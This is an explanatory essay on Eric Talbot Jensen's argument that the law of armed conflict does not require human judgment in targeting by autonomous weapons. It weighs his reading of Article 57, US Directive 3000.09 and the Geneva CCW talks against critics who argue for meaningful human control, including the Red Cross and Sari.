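# Eric Talbot Jensen's argument that the law of armed conflict does not require human judgment

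## What does the law of war ask of an attacker, and what is the dispute about human judgment?

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. It limits what an attacker may strike and requires the attacker to consider civilians beforehand and hold back if the likely harm to them is too great. States negotiated the main treaty text on attacks in the 1970s, when a person nearly always picked the target, so they had little reason to settle whether a human must choose the target for an attack to be lawful. The question arises now because some weapons find and strike targets after the last human instruction.

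Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argued in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020) that the law of armed conflict does not require human judgment. He also urged states to keep developing weapons that use machine learning, because he thought such weapons could improve compliance with the law. These claims need to be assessed separately, because machines may follow the law badly even if it does not require a human to decide.

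Jensen came to the subject from military practice. According to his BYU Law faculty profile, *Eric T. Jensen*, he spent twenty years in the United States Army as a cavalry officer and judge advocate (a military lawyer). He advised American forces in Bosnia and Baghdad and headed the Army's International Law Branch. After joining BYU in 2011, he spent a year as special counsel to the Defense Department's general counsel. He belonged to both groups of experts that wrote the Tallinn Manuals, which set out how international law applies to cyber operations.

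### Three rules and one loitering munition

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, helps illustrate the rules. It is an unmanned aircraft that circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a description of one model, the Harpy NG, which can stay in the air for up to nine hours. A person designates the area, and the munition attacks whatever it finds there that matches set parameters, in this case those of enemy radars, without anyone approving the particular radar.

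Suppose a commander plans to send a Harpy over a strip of enemy-held territory to open a path for aircraft through enemy air defences.

The rule of distinction allows attacks to be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An air-defence radar is a military objective, but the radar at a civilian airport or weather station normally is not. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must also take all feasible steps to verify the target. So the commander has to find out what else in the strip emits a radar signal. If the munition's parameters cannot distinguish an airport's radar from a missile battery's, the commander must establish in some other way that the munition will not encounter an airport radar, or choose a different weapon.

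Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A pilot sent against one known radar can weigh that radar against the houses around it. Our commander does not know which radar the Harpy will find, or when, and so has to estimate the civilian harm for the whole strip over the whole flight. The military advantage is uncertain too, because the radar it finds may cover tonight's route or nothing that matters.

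Then come the precautions, which Article 57 spells out:

- In all military operations, and not only in attacks, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians.
- Planners must choose weapons and tactics that avoid incidental civilian harm, or at least minimise it. For the Harpy that could mean a narrower strip, a shorter flight or an hour when the roads are empty.
- Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If knocking out either of two radars would open the path, a munition that dives on the first matching signal has made no such comparison.
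- The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Loitering munitions cause the most trouble for the duty to cancel an attack. In the sixth hour of flight, the enemy may drive a mobile radar into a village, or refugees may stop beside it, making the commander's estimate wrong even though it was sound at launch. Older weapons have a version of this problem, since no gunner can call back a shell, but a shell is in the air for only seconds or minutes. Jensen accepts that some attacks cannot be stopped once they have begun, but he sets a stricter condition for autonomous weapons. All of them must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence from outside or evidence they gather themselves. A munition that is out of radio contact and recognises only radar signals would seem to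 fail this condition.

The commander in this example has exercised a good deal of judgment, but only about an area and a span of hours. The dispute is over whether that is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law, holds that the rules call for context-specific judgments by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. It believes AI must be designed and used in attacks so that combatants can still make those judgments. Jensen reads the same rules as requiring that an analysis be completed, whether by a person or a machine.

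### How the rules bind, and what a weapons review does

The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 does not bind it as treaty law. But customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Jensen treats the precautions in the second paragraph of Article 57, which include the duties to verify, to minimise harm and to cancel, as customary law, and so as binding on every state that uses weapons.

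A legal argument based on the exact words of Article 57, such as "those who plan or decide", is stronger against a party to the Protocol than against the United States, which is not a party, because customary law has no authoritative wording. A rule that only humans may select targets would have to come from a treaty or from the practice and beliefs of states. Jensen therefore focuses much of his argument on what governments have said.

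The law also applies to weapons before anyone fires them. Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties to conduct a weapons review, a legal examination to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts reviews under its own Defense Department rules. For the Harpy, reviewers would want to know how reliably it distinguishes one kind of radar from another, and in what surroundings it becomes less reliable. Jensen thinks states should repeat the review if a weapon adapts or "learns" in the field.

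Jensen relies heavily on this procedure. He treats a machine's ability to distinguish lawful targets, weigh harm and break off an attack as matters to test in review. He also concedes that states do not always strictly observe the duty to conduct reviews. Even a careful review clears a weapon only for a type of use, so a commander cannot learn from it whether there will be an airport in the strip on the day of an attack.

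### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon here means one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's definition is nearly the same, but governments have not agreed on an international definition. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the American categories depend mainly on the human operator's role rather than how sophisticated the machine is.

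The Harpy of the early 1990s arguably qualifies as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The analysis also describes the Altius, a much newer drone from the American company Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. Its operators reportedly make the final decision on each target, so in practice it is used as a semi-autonomous weapon. A decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets but leaves the final decision to people, is not an autonomous weapon either, however little time they spend deciding.

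Even if the operator's choice of target is what separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, the distinction can be unclear. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A hypothetical in Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking what the operator selected. The Harpy raises the same problem, which the semi-autonomous category was supposed to avoid.

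The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. By that definition, the Harpy is autonomous because of what it does in its last moments, so it is natural to ask what part a person played in them. The British government told the 2019 talks in Geneva that focusing on particular functions was unlikely to be enough to ensure human control. It said that control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards across a weapon's whole life, from development to operation, and that direct human involvement in every action might be neither practical nor desirable.

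Under the British view, a Harpy could count as under human control even though nobody chose which radar it would attack, because people tested the weapon, set its parameters, drew the boundaries of the search area and decided when to launch. Under the Red Cross view, the weapon could fall outside human control on the same facts, because no person took the decisive step of choosing the target.

Each approach has a weakness. Focusing on the final moments can undervalue the careful work that precedes them, which is most of the work in modern targeting. The whole-life view risks allowing nearly anything, since every weapon has designers, testers and a commander. British wording has since changed somewhat. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes more recent British doctrine as seeking "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Meaningful human control" is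 the name of the position opposed to Jensen's, that people must keep substantive and informed control over the use of force.

Jensen borrows a broader definition from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, under which a weapon is autonomous if it holds an encoded goal and can act in its surroundings to further that goal. Taken literally, this would include many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades. That helps his case, because if many familiar weapons count as autonomous, it is harder to argue that the law has always required a person to be involved when a target is selected. He does, however, set aside any future weapons with what he calls cognition.

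### The talks in Geneva

States have argued about this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework with 128 parties that regulates or bans weapons states regard as excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The parties agreed in 2013 to take up lethal autonomous weapons, and a Group of Governmental Experts has since become the main venue for discussing them.

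The group decides by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an outcome. On 4 September, the day set for a decision, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian resistance had put agreement in doubt. The document under discussion could prepare the way for international rules but was not itself a treaty.

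Talks of this kind do not make law by themselves. If they produced a new protocol, it would bind the states that accepted it. When a government declares in Geneva that existing law does or does not require a human decision, its statement is also evidence of what states believe the law to be, and that belief is one of the two elements of customary international law.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

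The best-known official phrase about human judgment comes from US Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The directive was issued in 2012, and the version in force when Jensen wrote had been amended in 2017. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the commanders and operators who use them.

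This does not mean that a person must approve every strike, though some officials have read it that way. In 2021 an American colonel said that department policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, replied that he was "simply wrong". *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS news report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's approval procedure for weapons that, by definition, engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

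The word "appropriate" makes the directive flexible. A 2018 American government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, explains that no single level of judgment suits every situation. The directive's fixed requirements are mostly about procedure and engineering. Weapons must undergo realistic testing. They must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision. The directive does not ban a new American weapon built to hunt radars as the Harpy does, but such a weapon would fall outside those exemptions and need both approvals.

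In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but as of early December the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest that the department has made public. Congress may also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into American statute. A Senate committee's draft defense bill, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes, would do so, though NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what such judgment would involve.

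None of these texts is international law. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not cover the CIA. The department can rewrite it without asking another government. One paragraph of the directive covers designing weapons for human judgment, and a separate paragraph tells those who use them to obey the law of war. An American officer who ignored the paragraph on judgment would be breaking department policy. Whether the attack was also unlawful would depend on the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and on whether those rules already require human judgment, which Jensen denies.

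## Why does Jensen conclude that the law requires no human decision?

Jensen starts from what governments have agreed to, and on this point he finds that they have agreed to very little. Jensen summarises his argument in the abstract of *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* and restates it later in 2020 in *Autonomy and Precautions*. In those two texts it has five steps:

1. States make international law. Scholars, campaigners and the Red Cross can influence states but cannot bind them.
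2. In the CCW talks, states disagreed about whether a human must select and engage targets.
3. Since states have not agreed on such a requirement, the law does not now contain one.
4. States could still create one.
5. Meanwhile they should continue to research and develop weapons that use machine learning, because such weapons promise better compliance with the law and new ways to protect people.

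Jensen assumes the first step more than he argues for it. The third relies on a default that many international lawyers accept, that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. This is a good reply to anyone who says that states have recently made a new rule for autonomous weapons, because a new customary rule would need broad agreement. It is less effective if the requirement for a human decision is already in an old rule. States settled the text of Article 57 in 1977, and if its words already presuppose a human attacker, states don't need to reach a new consensus in Geneva. Jensen therefore also has to show that Article 57 does not presuppose a human attacker, which is the purpose of the second article. Critics dispute both parts of the case.

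The last step is a policy recommendation based on a prediction about technology.

### What governments said in 2019

Most of the evidence about states in *Autonomy and Precautions* comes from the Geneva session of March 2019. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany supported the view that the law requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. He cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found no agreement on who in the chain of command must exercise this control. The commander who sets the rules of engagement has a different kind of control from the commander who orders a particular attack, and the soldier who carries out the order may have a third kind. Crootof also noted that several states thought the idea of meaningful human control too vague to be useful.

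The United Kingdom told the same session that nobody had produced clear empirical evidence that existing law was inadequate. It suspected that the underlying concern was whether machines could meet the legal standards, and said that using weapons that could not meet them would be unlawful. It argued that states should ensure they were meeting their existing obligations before pressing for special legislation. It also said that the appropriate level of human involvement would depend on the operational context, including the abilities and limits of the personnel using the weapon.

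The British statements only partly support Jensen. In them, Britain treats human control as something to ensure, and objects mainly to requiring it at the specific moment when a weapon selects its target. The statements are good evidence that states disagreed about what control means, but much weaker evidence that any state thought control unnecessary.

Jensen found his strongest support in a speech by Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, whose office Jensen had advised until 2017. In *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference*, Ney (2019) saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He argued that the treaties are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and that human control can be a useful means to those ends but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Ney also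 stated Jensen's first premise, that states make international law for states, and added that states that conduct military operations should have a particular say.

Ney acknowledged that statements about existing law also help to shape customary law, and his own speech was such a statement. Greece and Germany can also help to shape it through their own statements.

Ney and Jensen differ on one point. Ney said that other delegations were wrong to assume that autonomy hands decisions to a machine. He argued that a weapon that locks on to an enemy tank better carries out its commander's intent, so autonomy has in practice increased human control over force. In his view, whether people have delegated a decision depends on how they use the weapon. Jensen accepts that autonomous weapons may select and engage targets without constant or even "decisive" human control, and argues that this too can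 be lawful. Ney's speech therefore supports Jensen's claim that the law contains no free-standing principle of human control, but it gives less support to the claim that a machine may make the decision itself.

Jensen concludes from these statements that every autonomous weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict, and that states have reached no consensus on how much human control compliance requires. The first conclusion is uncontroversial. The second looks right for 2019, but four governments are a small sample of the CCW's parties, and a customary rule can form without unanimity. The strength of the argument depends on how many states take each side, and on whether that has changed since 2019.

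### The "best application possible"

Even if the law does not require a human decision, somebody has to judge whether a machine's decisions are good enough. Jensen proposes that weapons using machine learning should be held to the "best application possible" of the law, instead of the "best application humanly possible". He had developed this contrast two years earlier in a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, *The human nature of international humanitarian law* (2018).

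Under the human standard, armed forces could use machine learning to help a person decide, but there would be little point in researching weapons that decide for themselves, since no test result could make those weapons lawful. Under Jensen's standard, such a weapon could be lawful if it applied the rules well enough, and governments ought to encourage its development.

Jensen gives the example of a hostile fighter standing in a crowd of civilians. He imagines a weapon connected to sensors across the area, which supply data that no soldier could observe. The weapon analyses this data faster than a human brain could. If it had a statistically better chance of telling the fighter from the civilians than a human would, Jensen argues, it would not matter that no human had applied the principle of distinction. He mentions machines' successes in medical diagnosis and complex games as a reason to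 take the possibility of such a weapon seriously.

The ICRC blog post, however, offers two measures of a better result: applying the rule correctly more often, and killing and injuring fewer civilians. A weapon that seldom misidentifies anyone but carries a large warhead might do well on the first and badly on the second. The two measures differ more for proportionality. The post says that people who share this outlook consider the best application of that rule to be the one that causes the least collateral damage while still accomplishing the mission. But even the least harmful attack available can cause excessive harm. A reviewer would need to know which measure to use before testing anything.

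Jensen's standard of "best application possible" is also a proposal, since he is saying what the legal standard "should be". States have not agreed on it, so his argument from lack of consensus applies to it as much as to the human judgment requirement. Taken literally, it might even require more of armed forces than present law, which requires only feasible precautions. The post notes that if autonomous weapons would spare more civilians, some people will argue that states are obliged to develop them.

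Jensen argues, fairly, that doubts about whether machines will ever be this good do not settle whether the law would allow such a machine if someone built it. A sceptical government can decline to fund the research, but it needs a separate legal argument to claim that other governments are barred from funding it.

### Reading Article 57

Jensen supports his view that a machine could complete the analysis in Article 57 by going through its provisions one by one. For each, he asks what the attacker has to work out and whether anything in the law stops a machine from doing it.

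The duty of constant care applies even to unarmed machines. An autonomous supply truck would have to avoid injuring civilians and damaging their buildings. An unmanned aircraft would have to keep clear of civilian air traffic, and it should not crash into houses if it loses its radio link. Jensen takes these cases from the legal scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja and treats them as matters of design and sensible use. He also applies the duty to cyber operations, for which the second Tallinn Manual interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation at all times. If no person is watching an autonomous cyber tool, presumably the tool itself has to maintain that awareness.

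The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" is more awkward for Jensen's argument because it most naturally describes people. The ICRC holds that these people must make the judgments themselves. Jensen replies that the text does not clearly require this, and he turns to the records of the conference that negotiated the Protocol. The Swiss delegation complained that the wording was ambiguous and might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Delegations from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar points. According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a very large majority nevertheless wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where junior officers may have to make very serious decisions.

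Jensen concludes that the phrase covers everyone with a real part in the decision, including commanders at every level who send autonomous weapons into battle and the people who research, produce, review and approve those weapons. On this reading, the phrase gives the machine no special task of its own. The people around it keep their legal duties, which Jensen thinks also answers the complaint that nobody would be accountable. The records he cites support a broad reading of who is responsible. But the delegates were arguing about rank, and nothing he quotes from them suggests that they considered whether a machine could make the decision.

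### Ekelhof's pilot

Jensen argues that the person who delivers a weapon often makes no legal judgment about the target. He takes his example from *Autonomous weapons* (2018), another post on the ICRC's blog, by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. The example is a response to Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, two writers on meaningful human control, who argue that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense.

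In Ekelhof's example, a pilot flies an F-16 against an enemy position. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot receives a briefing on the intelligence, and the aircraft's systems hold the target's details. Bad weather then keeps the pilot from seeing the target clearly. The onboard computer suggests when to release the weapon, and a guidance system steers it to the target. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law, but trusts the chain of command and the equipment.

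Jensen says such attacks happen all the time, and that much the same is true of artillery and most weapons fired beyond the line of sight. The example is convincing evidence only that the law does not require a fresh legal judgment from the last person in the chain. People chose the pilot's target and a lawyer reviewed it, but when a Harpy takes off, nobody has chosen the particular radar it will attack.

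Ekelhof concluded that control over modern attacks is distributed among many people, and that an analysis of control should start from this fact. She also wrote in her post that whatever consensus states had in 2018 rested on the idea that all weapons should be subject to some form of human involvement. Her argument is therefore evidence against requiring the person who pulls the trigger to make the decision, but it is compatible with requiring that some human make it.

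### Verification, weighing and calling off

To satisfy the duty to verify, a machine would have to establish that its target is a military objective. Jensen separates the technological question of what the machine can do from the legal question of whether any law forbids it to try. On the legal question, he finds only the assertion that humans must be involved, which states have not accepted as binding. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly concludes that the principle of distinction limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

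The people planning an attack choose its means and methods, but Jensen says the weapon must also be capable of complying with this rule. He calls the rule technology-neutral because it applies in the same way to bows, bombers and robots. He finds no additional requirement for autonomous weapons.

To apply the proportionality rule, the machine would have to compare expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. Jensen relies on the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that this test is a product of history and not intrinsically tied to human commanders, so lawyers could adapt it to machines. Kurosaki also argues that the Martens Clause, a principle that opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke, favours a weapon that would harm fewer people, because the purpose of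 the law is to protect them.

Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who observes that the legal terms are vague by design, to leave room for context and expert judgment and to let commanders defend their decisions afterwards. A learning system needs examples with precise labels, and for proportionality such labels may be almost impossible to produce. Jensen responds that technological and conceptual limits of this kind are not insurmountable legal obstacles. That is consistent with his method, but it leaves a serious difficulty unresolved. If nobody can say precisely what counts as a correct answer, testers will struggle to show that a weapon gives correct answers.

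Jensen regards the ability to cancel or suspend an attack as partly a design requirement, and he sees nothing inherent in autonomous weapons that would prevent them from meeting it.

Jensen concedes that the last provision, on choosing among several objectives, involves a decision that "inherently requires judgment". He infers that the weapon would have to make such decisions correctly, and that reviewers would likely have to check whether it can. He then argues that the provision favours autonomous weapons, because they can wait over an area and collect information for longer than a person could, and they do not get tired, frightened or vengeful.

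Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Ashley Deeks on how AI can help armed forces manage doubt, for instance about whether someone is holding a video camera or a rocket launcher. But Deeks is describing algorithms that give recommendations to people. This is an argument for decision-support systems, and a government could accept it in full and still insist that a human choose every target.

### The limits Jensen accepts

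Jensen consistently makes his conclusion conditional on the weapon's ability to comply with the law. He argues that states may not develop or use an autonomous weapon that cannot take the required precautions, and in the ICRC blog post he insists that thorough testing must prove that a weapon can apply the law before anyone fields it.

Jensen does not say that present machines can do all this. *Autonomy and Precautions* accepts that technology was then incapable of human-like judgment, and says only that machines may in future complete the analysis as well as people or better. Jensen also found no public record of anyone using a fully autonomous tool in cyber operations. He does refer to the success of autonomous weapons already in service, including the Harpy and two American gun systems, Phalanx and C-RAM. But the C-RAM fires at incoming rockets and mortar rounds, so it hardly ever has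 to tell a fighter from a civilian, and its record is little evidence that a machine could identify a fighter in a crowd.

He is less cautious about the future. He writes that machines' ability to assess battlefield data "will continually increase" and that linking sensors to algorithms will "assuredly" help commanders gather and use intelligence. He cites no test in which an autonomous weapon applied distinction or proportionality better than soldiers did. His legal claim does not depend on such a test, but his recommendation to states relies on the expectation that autonomous weapons will eventually pass one.

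### The 2026 article

Jensen has kept working on military AI. His CV lists a 2024 article on battlefield AI and war crimes prosecutions, and a September 2025 talk on AI and the recognition of surrender. In *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict*, published in a law journal's winter issue, Megan Hofstetter and Jensen (2026) examine how technology is changing where wars happen, who fights them and what means they use. They argue that some old constraints are fading, including geography and the assumption that wars are fought between states, while cyberspace, outer space and AI-enabled weapons raise new problems. They consider the core principles of the law robust and favour adjusting existing norms over wholesale reform.

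The abstract is consistent with Jensen's 2020 position. It does not mention a human judgment requirement, and Hofstetter and Jensen still prefer existing rules to new ones. The tone has shifted a little, though. In 2020 Jensen stressed that the rules applied regardless of technology and that autonomous weapons faced no additional legal requirement. Hofstetter and Jensen now expect increasing pressure on how armed forces apply those rules, and they call for "nuanced adaptation" of proportionality, distinction, precautions and the definition of an attack. States that want a human role could try to add one through such an adaptation, although the abstract does not propose this.

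## Does existing law, or agreement among states, require human control?

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the weapons-review provision, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Richard Moyes of that group later developed the idea with Heather Roff. Their first premise is that almost everyone would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Their second premise, which prompted Ekelhof's example of the pilot, is that a person pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompt does not exercise enough control.

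Anyone who accepts both premises has to reject both a weapon with no operator and one whose operator approves whatever appears on the screen. Roff and Moyes think real control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time and someone accountable for the result. But neither premise is a statement of law, so a government could adopt both as policy and still agree with Jensen that no treaty or custom obliges it to.

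Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, sort the arguments for human control by its purpose. One purpose is to catch mistakes. Image-recognition software has taken a turtle for a rifle, which a sentry would hardly do, so a person may be a useful check even on a machine that makes fewer errors overall. Another is to keep someone accountable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander whose munition hits a school because of a bizarre perceptual error may have had neither. A third argument, from dignity, is that a decision to kill should come from someone able to recognise the value of the life at stake.

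These aims require more control over some weapons than others. A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship may need only a supervisor who can stop it. A Harpy that circles for hours over inhabited land leaves much more room for error. Some supporters would require a person to choose its targets unless states had agreed on an exception.

Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that meaningful human control had broad support but no consensus on what it required. She proposed that existing humanitarian protections should be the minimum for any definition. Her observation helps Jensen, because it is hard to prove that a customary rule exists when its supporters don't agree on what it requires. But it has little bearing on the meaning of Article 57, which is much older.

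### The case from the words of Article 57

The legal argument for human control begins with the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Moyes argued in 2016 that these words refer to humans, so a machine may not identify and attack an objective unless a person applies legal judgment to that specific objective at that time. He called programming the task into a machine "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law".

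The Red Cross makes a more developed argument in a 2026 paper, which Sari (2026) examines closely in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Red Cross accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but it argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and cannot delegate that decision. It thinks a person's or object's status depends on context and values that a general target profile cannot capture.

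Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is switched on, the Red Cross concludes that people must make all these assessments beforehand. The commander who launches a Harpy must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the strip and at any point in its flight. That is realistic only for a small area, a short time and a narrow class of targets, so the Red Cross wants limits on all three. It recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that attack people directly, but it does not treat every autonomous weapon as unlawful.

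Jensen would probably answer that Article 57 addresses humans but does not require them to carry out each step themselves, since in his published work he takes the phrase to cover commanders, developers and reviewers. A commander already verifies targets with scouts and satellites. Scouts and satellites, however, report to a person who then decides, whereas the Harpy acts on what it finds, which weakens the comparison.

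Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that the law gives no general answer on how people and machines must share these tasks. Some states and experts believe the law is concerned with effects, so it allows any combination of people and machines if the effects are lawful. They see human involvement as a way to make up for technical shortcomings that engineers may one day overcome. Others believe the law also requires people to do the evaluating, however good the machines become. An intermediate view is that humans alone are responsible but may rely on machines, and perhaps should, when this makes unlawful harm less likely. Jensen's position is close to this intermediate view, since he keeps the legal duties with people and lets the machine complete the analysis.

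### Sari's objection to the Red Cross

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, rejects the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments. His argument is about when verification ends, and he argues that the duty to verify concerns the particular thing about to be attacked. An attacker may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

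He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was verified. With a Harpy, people do the legal classification before launch, when they decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load the radars' signatures. The munition does the other tasks, wholly or in part. Nobody can finish verifying the target at launch, because no particular radar has been singled out yet.

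If humans had to complete every legal assessment themselves, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion because they think the law requires discretion, which machines lack. The Red Cross and most states do not accept it, so Sari thinks they have to give up the claim that humans must complete every assessment themselves.

The case law Sari collects makes it difficult for the Red Cross to reply that a careful judgment about the whole strip is verification enough. In the *Dragomir Milošević* case, over attacks on Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to assess lawfulness by the character of whole zones and looked at who was targeted in each incident.

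Sari also answers an argument that another scholar, Damian Copeland, bases on the Protocol's wording. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and Copeland reads words such as "doubt" as referring to human thought. Sari replies that a machine meets this requirement if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether the level is high enough is a question about the programming. This seems right for the presumption, although it assumes that the machine's confidence reliably indicates how often it is wrong.

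Jensen also makes a weaker argument from the French text. He reads its phrase "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque" as not limited to natural persons, unlike the English and Spanish versions. But the negotiators in 1977 had only people in mind as planners, whichever language they worked in.

Sari's conclusion is close to Jensen's, but Sari's qualifications would restrict armed forces more than Jensen's summary suggests. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets. If people could verify a target with more confidence than the machine allows, Sari thinks this duty requires their involvement, other things being equal. The duty does not require it when the delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine is good enough. On this reading, the law does not generally require human judgment, but it can require human involvement in a particular attack.

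Proportionality creates a further difficulty. Sari argues that nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage until the actual target is known, which for a Harpy happens in flight. The weapon would then have to send its data to a person and wait, make the comparison itself, or abort whenever civilians or their property might be at risk. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy aborts if the radar stops transmitting, but a radar's silence does not indicate whether refugees have stopped beside it.

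### What a disagreement among states can prove

The disagreement in Geneva that Jensen relies on does not settle what an existing treaty means. Under the ordinary rules of interpretation, later practice is an authoritative guide to a treaty's meaning when it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. Because the states in Geneva disagree, their positions cannot add a requirement to Article 57 or remove one from it.

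States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be of a target. Sari notes that under the British manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial", while Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain want reasonable certainty. Nobody concludes from this that there is no duty to verify. The comparison with human control is limited, though, because these governments agree that the duty to verify exists and disagree only about its content, while they disagree about both the existence and the content of a duty of human control.

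The burden of proof is on Jensen's opponents. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that no rule makes the legality of using a weapon depend on specific authorisation, so they have to identify a prohibition. Their best candidate is the wording of Article 57, which shows more clearly that humans bear the duties than that humans must personally perform every part of them. Jensen's conclusion therefore seems plausible, but it depends much more on his reading of the treaty than on his count of governments.

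### Humanity and public conscience

Opponents of autonomous weapons also cite the Martens Clause as a possible source of a requirement for human control. Under this clause, which has appeared in treaties on war since 1899, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty rule covers a case.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow invokes the clause against autonomous weapons. He argues that even in war a killer must acknowledge the enemy as a person, and that when a machine chooses the target, nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. The campaign group Human Rights Watch argues that humanity requires compassion, which machines lack, and that widespread unease about delegating killing to machines is evidence of public conscience. Boulanin and colleagues report that some advocates go further and treat the clause's principles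 as peremptory, meaning states could not agree to set them aside.

Kurosaki, on whom Jensen relies, draws the opposite conclusion from the clause. Russia has made a related argument to the CCW that autonomous weapons remove risks arising from an operator's mistakes or mental state. It did not expressly mention the clause. Critics also ask whose conscience counts, since opinion surveys have not been unanimous and people's answers may depend on what they are told the weapon would achieve.

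Sparrow and Kurosaki disagree about what humanity requires, which the clause does not specify. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can create an obligation by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. It gives a government a reason to negotiate a ban, but it is a weak basis for claiming that another government's weapon is already illegal.

### General principles and human rights

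Shany and Shereshevsky, who cite both of Jensen's 2020 articles, want meaningful human control. But they assume for the sake of argument that a weapon could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions without direct human control. They also find it difficult to say that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons in the absence of a specific agreement. They disagree with Jensen about whether something beyond those rules should require human control.

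They are the critics discussed here who engage Jensen by name. Roff and Moyes, Crootof, and Sparrow developed their arguments before his articles appeared, and Sari's paper argues against the Red Cross. The Red Cross opposes the view that Jensen and several governments hold, but its argument does not depend on his.

Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that lawyers could base a requirement of human control on the principle of humanity, using it to fill a gap in the rules. The Red Cross reasoned similarly in 2009, when it drew on humanity and military necessity to argue that attackers must use no more force than they need, even against lawful targets. Important states and commentators largely rejected this argument, and Shany and Shereshevsky expect a control requirement on the same basis to meet similar resistance.

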